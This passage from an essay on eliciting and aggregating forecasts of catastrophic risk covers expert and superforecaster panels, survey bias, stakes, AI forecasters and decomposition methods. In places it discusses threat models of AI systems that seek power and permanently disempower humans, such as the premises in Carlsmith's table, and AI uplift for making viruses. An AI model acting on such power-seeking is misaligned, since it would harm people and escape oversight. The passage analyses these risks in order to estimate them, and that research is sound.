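Suppose we treat each group as one forecaster and use Bayes' rule to update the odds that the experts understood AI progress better. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would raise those odds by a factor of about 65. But the same few companies produced all four results using the same methods. If the results should count as a single surprise, the odds rise by a factor of only two to four.

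Forecasting specialists disagree about this too. According to Astral Codex Ten, some treat the repeated underestimates of AI progress since 2022 as a single correlated error, which good forecasters should expect occasionally. Others suspect that in AI, starting from base rates works less well than reasoning from big ideas such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten lists as another underestimate.

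The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect rapid progress in it, and AI happened to be the field where progress was rapid.

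Even if one side forecast AI progress clearly more accurately than the other, that would not settle the dispute about extinction. Someone can predict AI systems' exam scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether very capable systems will escape control.

The near-zero correlation between the XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates does not mean that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and luck weakens correlations:

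observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If reliability were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.11. With 169 participants, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction, so the XPT could not have detected one that small. The result does rule out a strong relationship between short-run scores and views on risk.

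More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### A broader panel

Studies also differ in whom they count as experts. The XPT's expert figures for AI came from about 30 AI specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who are asked for forecasts every month. The 277 experts who took part in the round reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. That round also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

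The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which covered catastrophic risk and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For one question, respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

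Here the superforecasters gave the highest figure, although in the XPT they gave far lower figures than the experts for catastrophe and extinction. Evidently they don't give low figures for every question about AI. A failure in a power grid or a hospital system could kill 50 people, and disasters of that size have many precedents to reason from. The public's answer is harder to interpret, because in the XPT's companion survey its percentages fell between the two groups' medians.

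LEAP also asked about a global catastrophe caused directly by AI, using the same threshold as the XPT, and it asked separately about worlds with slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow world AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
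| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Their medians without either condition were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's AI specialists had put the risk by 2100 at 12%. The LEAP experts gave a lower figure even for a world of rapid progress, and they answered after almost four years in which AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Part of the difference may come from the phrase "directly caused by AI", which could exclude a war or a pandemic in which AI played a supporting role. The two panels also contain different people, and a panel of mostly economists and policy researchers may well judge AI differently from a panel of AI specialists.

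The institute also calculated what share of total catastrophic risk each expert attributed to AI. The median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. In their written reasons, experts with high shares said AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those with low shares thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. An organiser who wants good estimates of those dangers will need to recruit people who study them.

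### People who don't reply

Most of those who receive an invitation to a survey ignore it, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 15% of the people invited reply, and 40% of them put the risk at 10% or more. Call the reply rate r and the share of worried respondents p. The unknown is q, the share of non-respondents who would have given such an answer. Then

share among everyone invited = r × p + (1 − r) × q

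The first term is 0.15 × 0.40 = 6%. The second is 0% if none of the non-respondents are worried and 85% if all of them are. The share of all invitees who are worried is therefore between 6% and 91%.

The width of that range depends only on the reply rate. At a 15% reply rate, the range is as wide with 3,000 respondents as with 30. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about 10% replied, and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The share of all invited researchers who would do so could therefore be anything from 5% to 95%. A median is even less constrained, because if fewer than half reply, the overall median could be anywhere.

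Nobody believes the extremes, since they require every non-respondent to think alike. A more useful exercise is to ask how much likelier worried people would have to be to reply. If they are k times as likely as unworried people, then

share among everyone invited = p ÷ (p + k × (1 − p))

With p at 40%, this gives:

| Worried people are... | Share of everyone invited who are worried |
|---|---|
| half as likely to reply | 57% |
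| equally likely | 40% |
| twice as likely | 25% |
| three times as likely | 18% |
| five times as likely | 12% |

A factor of two seems possible for a survey that mentions human extinction in its invitation. The effect could also be in the opposite direction if people who worry about AI are tired of surveys about it.

An organiser can learn something about k by following up a small random sample of the people who didn't reply, using payment, phone calls and a single question. Suppose 75% of that sample answer, and 20% of those who answer are worried. Then the views of only a quarter of the non-respondents remain unknown, and the range shrinks from 6–91% to about 19–40%, leaving sampling error aside. This would probably be a better use of money than sending another thousand invitations.

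Panels such as LEAP have a different problem, because they include only people who agreed to join a panel that asks for forecasts every month. If all 339 LEAP panelists received the second wave, 82% of them answered it, so the whole panel's median would lie between the 39th and 61st percentiles of the answers received, however the others would have answered. That range doesn't account for the views of people who would not join such a panel.

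Open surveys can have even more lopsided samples. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey by AI Digest whose participants tended to be junior, to expect powerful AI fairly soon, and to think a catastrophe quite likely. This matters less for their forecasts of 2025, which can be checked against what happened, but their median estimate for catastrophe mostly reflects who chose to take the survey.

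### People with a stake in the answer

An AI safety charity will raise money more easily if the danger looks large. An engineer who holds shares in an AI company may lose money if the government takes the danger seriously. The company can also gain from alarm, because alarm makes its product seem very powerful. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, suggests in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that alarming forecasts may for some people be partly a marketing strategy. She also thinks technology executives may overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers protect them, which would bias them towards underestimating the danger.

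A single organisation can have both motives. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) mentions that the AI company Anthropic, in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, warns investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in a prospectus, since doing so protects them if investors later complain, but they also publish it to sell shares. The warning may be sincere, but we can infer little from it about what probability the company's staff would give.

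Forecasters also have a stake in their own reputations. In a September 2026 Financial Times column, the economist Tim Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster. Babson's predictions weren't especially good, but he heavily advertised the successful ones, and the advertising worked. A track record is therefore much better evidence of skill if someone other than the forecaster kept it and included the failures.

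A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it than when they stand to gain from it. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google in 2023 and warned about the technology he had helped to create, though he also cited his age as a reason for leaving. But the employees who leave an AI company over its dangers will usually be the most worried ones, so a panel of former employees would overstate how worried the staff are. Sincere people can also give imprecise estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Hinton at about 50%, while Harford quotes him more recently calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

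Disclosing such interests helps readers only if they can connect them to the answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its 272 experts may have commercial or policy interests, and it kept their answers anonymous. Anonymity lets an employee give a figure that would embarrass their employer, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether people with a stake answered differently. Panel organisers could allow this check and keep answers anonymous by publishing the median for each type of declared interest, as long as no category is so small that it identifies its members.

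If those medians differ, the stake may not be the cause. People who join safety charities were often worried before anyone paid them, and people who join AI companies may have been unworried to begin with. Telling a random half of the panel that their names will appear beside their forecasts could isolate part of the effect, because any difference between the halves must come from the publicity or from chance. This test would not detect an incentive that influences people even in private.

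Organisers can also recruit equal numbers from each side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a 22-person project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Recruiting this way ensures that each side's best arguments are heard, but it makes the median of the whole panel nearly meaningless. If the two sides' estimates don't overlap, as in this project, the median falls between those of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. Replacing one or two people from one camp with people from the other would then move it into the larger camp's range. Organisers should publish each side's median separately and explain how they chose the participants.

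Excluding everyone with a stake would lose too much expertise, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. An organiser could instead have them serve as witnesses, who explain what they know to the panel and answer its questions, while people with less to gain or lose give the probabilities.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any choice of judges can make estimates of existential risk from AI reliable enough to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, they argue that a probability alone doesn't justify a policy. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast has to be able to explain the forecast, unlike someone who predicts the odds in a horse race. Narayanan discloses that he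 advises LEAP and values it, so his objection is to estimates of extinction from AI and not to forecasting in general. A government can't avoid the issue by ignoring the estimates, since doing nothing also depends on a view of how large the risk is. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for explanations is a good reason to prefer judges who will write down how they reached a figure, even over judges with slightly better records.

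### AI systems as judges

Researchers can now ask AI models for estimates too. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in which several leading AI models forecast the probability of various disasters every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits a probability with a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The models also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. They don't get tired, so the organisers can ask about many dates and sizes of disaster. The institute presents AIRO as a supplement to asking people.

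Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. The AI figures are compatible with the LEAP experts' 0.3% and 2%, but this is weak confirmation because the experts' medians are on the web, where the models do their research. A model that can look up what people predicted may match them without any forecasting ability. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem with questions taken from forecasting websites in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

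They also found that many tests of AI forecasters leak the answer. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about past events as if they were still in the future. If someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the model can work out that the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. In one dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for reasons like this. Tests on events that are still in the future prevent leakage but not copying.

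The institute runs such a test, called ForecastBench. In July 2026 it announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system called Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 50. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human scores came from a single session in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen.

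*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who repeated the market price given in the question would score about 71. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after allowing for the number of tests, none did significantly better. That includes the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. Without a price, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5, barely more than a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Those models lacked the tools of the strongest systems, so 51.5 understates what AI can do alone. That score is still worrying for existential risk, where forecasters have no market price with a record of being right.

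The comparison between AI and human forecasters has changed quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, found that professional forecasters were well ahead of bots in four quarterly tournaments and still ahead of every individual bot in May 2026. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that AI models had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup by early September. The best AI systems are probably now about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary short-run questions.

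Nobody has shown this for several kinds of question that existential risk involves. Astral Codex Ten lists long-range questions, questions about AI progress, and conditional questions such as "if governments do this, how likely is that?" About a year earlier, the institute had tested the models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. AIRO's forecasts under faster and slower AI progress depend on conditional questions.

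Simulated experts look less promising. An organiser might ask a model to answer as a worried AI researcher and then as a sceptical economist, to get a cheap panel with a range of views. Specialists at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that prompting a model to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly doesn't work, because the model gives higher numbers on every question about AI without working out what the view implies. The range of answers then mostly reflects the roles the organiser wrote.

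More capable models can also make worse forecasts when growth might suddenly stop. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the first 60 steps of simulated epidemics and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The rank correlation between general capability and forecast quality, which is +1 if more capable models always do better and −1 if they always do worse, was −0.62. When the researchers replaced exponential growth with steady growth and kept the sudden falls, it was +0.61. The more capable models had detected the exponential trend and raised their high-end forecasts with it, so their errors were enormous when the trend ended. In a test on Brazilian hyperinflation, one model's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its forecasts still followed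 the trend, and its medians were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions conceal this kind of error. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that cases will exceed 1,000, and the true number turns out to be 500. The squared-error penalty is 0.9² = 0.81, whether the model's median was 2,000 or 2 billion. The authors therefore also used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared error over every possible threshold:

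CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the result will be z or less, y is the actual result, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This score penalises a median of 2 billion far more than one of 2,000. In data on American measles seasons from before the vaccine, more capable models had worse continuous scores at long range, while their yes-or-no scores stayed about the same.

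A catastrophe could follow this pattern, with harm growing quickly until people act to stop it. Some LEAP forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. A model whose reasoning includes this possibility but whose forecast still extends the trend will overestimate the risk, and its good record on yes-or-no questions won't reveal the problem. Telling the models what the data represented fixed the error for COVID-19, reduced it for measles and made no difference for hyperinflation. Until someone tests AIRO's models for this error, an organiser should report the models' forecasts separately from the panel's and not show them to panelists who haven't yet answered.

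## Helping one person reach an estimate

An organiser can help each judge think alone before the judges talk to each other. A sensible order is to train them briefly in probability, then have them find a starting figure from similar past cases, break the event into parts, check their reasoning, and only then write down a number with a range. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from events far more common than extinction.

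### Training in probability

Forecasting courses teach people to start from past frequencies, to average several estimates of their own, and to watch for common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of tournaments in which university teams forecast world events for the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

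In another tournament, organisers randomly gave people either about 30 minutes of training or popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) found that the trained group did better by 0.56 standard deviations, which puts the average trained forecaster at about the 71st percentile of the untrained group. An animated version of the training worked better than a static one. People who saw the animated version also attempted about 5% more questions, so it may have helped partly by keeping them interested.

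Little of this evidence concerns probabilities below 1%, and an improvement there would barely change the Brier score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%. On average, this error worsens their score by about 0.0001. Saying 90% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by 0.04, about 400 times as much. A course could therefore improve Brier scores a lot and still leave people overstating rare risks a hundredfold.

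*Long range subjective probability* is the nearest thing to a test on rare, distant events. It scored forecasts that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and countries' nuclear status, some of which couldn't be settled until 2022. The researchers deliberately chose uncommon changes with known antecedents, which human extinction lacks. Training is still worth an hour of a panel's time because it takes so little effort, but nobody has shown that it helps people tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

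### Starting from similar cases

Skilled forecasters take their base rates from a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Someone forecasting whether a ceasefire will last a year could start with the share of earlier ceasefires that lasted that long.

With no past human extinctions to count, a judge can only count the years without one, and the answer depends heavily on where the count begins. A textbook formula, which starts by treating every possible annual risk as equally likely, gives

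chance of extinction in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

where n is the number of years survived so far.

| Count starts from | Years survived | Chance over the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| The origin of our species | about 300,000 | 0.03% |
| The first nuclear weapon | 81 | 55% |

Neither figure is a serious estimate. The lower one relies on hundreds of thousands of years in which nobody had nuclear weapons or virology laboratories. The higher one comes mostly from the formula's starting assumption, because 81 years of survival is very little evidence. Reference classes are much more useful for parts of the question, such as how often laboratory workers infect themselves.

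Even a long record can mislead, because people can only look back on histories that their ancestors survived. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that this makes us underestimate catastrophic risk. Suppose intelligent life could evolve on 1,000 planets, and huge asteroids hit half of them. If every planet that was missed produces historians, but only a tenth of those that were hit do, 550 planets will have historians, and 50 of those will have an impact in their records. From these records, the historians would put the chance of an impact at about 9%, when it was really 50%.

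An asteroid struck about 65 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. A weaker impact might not have cleared the way for humans, and a stronger one might have killed our ancestors too. Humans could therefore expect to find an impact of roughly that size in their past, however common or rare such impacts are.

Researchers disagree about how far a judge should correct for this. On one view, a long record of survival is no evidence of safety, since anybody able to consult the record would find the same thing. On another, safe worlds produce more observers, so our existence is evidence that the risk is low. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of the doomsday argument to put the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or at least 18% over a century. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom instead used the age of the Earth. If some cosmic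 process often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such processes must be very rare.

Cosmologists have the same difficulty. According to *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda*, the calculated chance of observing the actual value of the cosmological constant depends completely on how one weights universes with different numbers of observers. Someone estimating a risk can avoid most of the dispute by using evidence that would exist whether or not humans had survived, such as craters on the Moon. For AI and engineered pathogens, the correction hardly matters because the record is too short to learn much from.

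### Breaking the event into parts

When there is no good reference class, a judge can split the event into steps and estimate the probability of each one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a well-known example. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimated the probability that AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

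| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
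| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

When an estimate is split into premises, a reader who finds 5% absurd can point to the premise they reject, which they couldn't do with a bare figure. But multiplying many probabilities can lower an estimate for several reasons unrelated to the risk.

One is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

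0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

which is almost three times as high. Once the first step has occurred, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance and the third 89%. An assessor who writes 50% three times has forgotten to update.

People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, as Carlsmith warned. The table shows what happens if someone's considered view is 95% for every step but they write 85% to be cautious.

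| Number of steps | Considered view | What they write | Considered ÷ written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 86% | 61% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 74% | 38% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. If the chain gives 5%, and there is a 2% chance of catastrophe when at least one step fails, the total is 5% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.9%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. He did not count other dangers from AI, such as people using it to seize power.

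Direct guesses can be biased too, because someone with a vivid story in mind may not notice how many separate things would have to go wrong. Listing several routes to disaster can also bias the estimate, since it tends to raise the judged probability. A judge can make a long chain, a short chain and a direct estimate, and then look into any large differences. Carlsmith's shorter version had three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and came to about 5%, as his six-premise version did. He acknowledged that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Giving the two versions to different people would be a better test.

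In May 2022, Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he revised. Small changes could account for the rise, since raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the product.

### Asking what would change the estimate

Another way to split an estimate is to pick an event that might happen sooner and ask what the risk would be if it happens and if it doesn't. As with estimates for different government policies, the average of the answers, weighted by how likely each case is, has to equal the overall figure, so the figures can be checked against each other without waiting for an outcome. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%, then says it would be 10% if a certain warning sign appeared and 1% if it didn't. If they also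 give the warning sign a 20% chance of appearing, their answers imply an overall risk of 2.8%, so at least one of their figures has to change.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used conditional estimates to find the events most worth watching. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events they considered at least 10% likely that would greatly change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

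A question scored well if the forecasters expected its answer to change their estimate a lot. For example, suppose a judge puts the risk at 1%, and an event with a 20% chance of happening might raise that estimate to 3%. The estimate should then fall to 0.5% if the event doesn't happen, so the average change is 0.8 percentage points. For an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening that would raise the estimate to 50%, the average change is only 0.1 points, even though the event sounds far more important.

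Of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison, nine scored higher than all ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harm more useful, while the experts cared more about how capable AI had become and whether developers had succeeded in aligning it, meaning getting it to pursue the goals they intend. The sample was tiny, and the experts were all worried while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference between the groups may not come from expertise. The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong.

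In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under various conditions.

| Condition | Median expert |
|---|---|
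| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the median expert's answers now put the risk at five times the original estimate.

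Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. AI had passed the test by then, but the respondents' median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels were different, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone failed to update as they had said they would. But people who imagine AI beating virologists on a test may also imagine it having many other abilities, and then find the actual result less alarming when it comes without them.

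They had some reason to be less alarmed in this case. The later survey accompanied a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI models and the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The median forecasts had been 27% with AI and 12% without it. Among people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the results. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

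An organiser who collects conditional forecasts should go back to the same people when a condition comes true. If their new estimates differ from the ones they predicted, the organiser should ask what else they had been imagining when they made the forecasts.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Sometimes a judge has a calculation to rely on, and it gives an extremely small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why the judge shouldn't simply adopt that figure. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound. X can happen when A is true or when it is false, so

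P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can provide only P(X | A). Suppose it is one in a billion. A reader who sees a 0.1% chance that the argument fails, and a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if it does, gets

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation wouldn't help.

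Assuming a 0.1% chance that an argument fails is not pessimistic. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1–2% of the time, even though they know lives depend on the dose. Arguments can also fail because they omit something important, even if the arithmetic is correct. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it.

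Ord and colleagues applied their argument to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on the harmless collisions that cosmic rays have always caused in space. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. It had not accounted for the fact that observers will always find that their own planet has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

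The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was black holes. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so keeping expected deaths below 1,000 required a probability below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be under 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good case for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as settling the question.

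They did praise physicists for building the safety case in layers. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and then similar ones created by cosmic rays would already have been dangerous. If that is wrong too, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

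When the estimate is one in a billion, a flawed argument is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it, because almost any alternative is higher. One objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. They also accept that their own argument could be mistaken. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the risk in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

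P(X | not A) is the hardest number to justify. An argument can be flawed because of a misplaced decimal or because physicists have misunderstood gravity, and the risk is very different in the two cases. If P(X | not A) were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example would be about two in a billion. A judge can use the formula to see which number matters most, but not to find its value.

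A 0.1% chance that an argument is wrong makes almost no difference to an estimate of several percent, but arguments about AI are much less secure than that. Someone who has only 50% confidence in an argument that puts the risk at 5%, and who would otherwise put it at 1%, should answer 3%.

### A number and a range

A single estimate doesn't show how easily the same person might have given a different one. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He got about 1% when he used low values for all the premises, and about 40% when he used high values.

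*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic way to produce a range. For a given type of attack, experts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They do this first for a world without AI and then for AI systems with particular test scores. Suppose 100 groups each try twice a year, with a 1% success rate and $50 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $300 million a year.

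The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then picks a value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to get a spread of possible results. The spread is wider if an expert's errors tend to be in the same direction. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If an expert who is too high on one quantity is too high on all of them, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81.

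Murray and colleagues developed the method for cyberattacks and collected the estimates through a group procedure called the IDEA protocol. They acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check such models against. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used a simpler model that combined historical cases, expert judgement and base rates. In that model, if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, although all the forecasts were highly uncertain. Both models will be harder to extend to human extinction, because it has no precedent, whereas criminals attack computers every day and terrorists have at least tried to use biological weapons.

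There is no standard tool for getting a range from one person either. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, reviewed methods for turning an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution and concluded that practical tools for routine use were still lacking. Testing these methods takes a lot of experts' time.

A judge can at least keep a record of how they got their answer. Suppose someone's chain of steps gives a 0.05% chance that an engineered pathogen will cause human extinction by 2100. They think there is a 20% chance that the chain is badly wrong, and in that case they would say 1%. Their estimate is then

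0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.24%

They might write "0.2%, and after another month of work my estimate would probably be between 0.05% and 1%". More than 80% of the figure comes from their doubts about the chain, so they should spend that month looking for better reasons for the 1% rather than refining the steps.

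## Running the discussion between judges

Once each judge has written down an estimate, the organiser can let them discuss their estimates. One may know about laboratory accidents that the others have never heard of. They may also have been answering different questions without realising it. In the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated who was responsible for dealing with risks to "AI welfare". Their comments showed something that an average of their ratings would have hidden, which is that some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans.

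Discussion can also make a panel's judgements worse. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a book chapter on expert advice in conservation, describes several ways this happens. Charismatic people can override those who know more. If the first few speakers agree, later ones may withhold contrary evidence because they doubt it or want to protect their reputations. Groups also tend to reach more extreme judgements than their members would alone, and to become overconfident about them.

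Deference does more damage than it seems to. Suppose ten judges have independent errors with variance s², and nine of them move halfway towards the one who spoke first. The variance of their average is then

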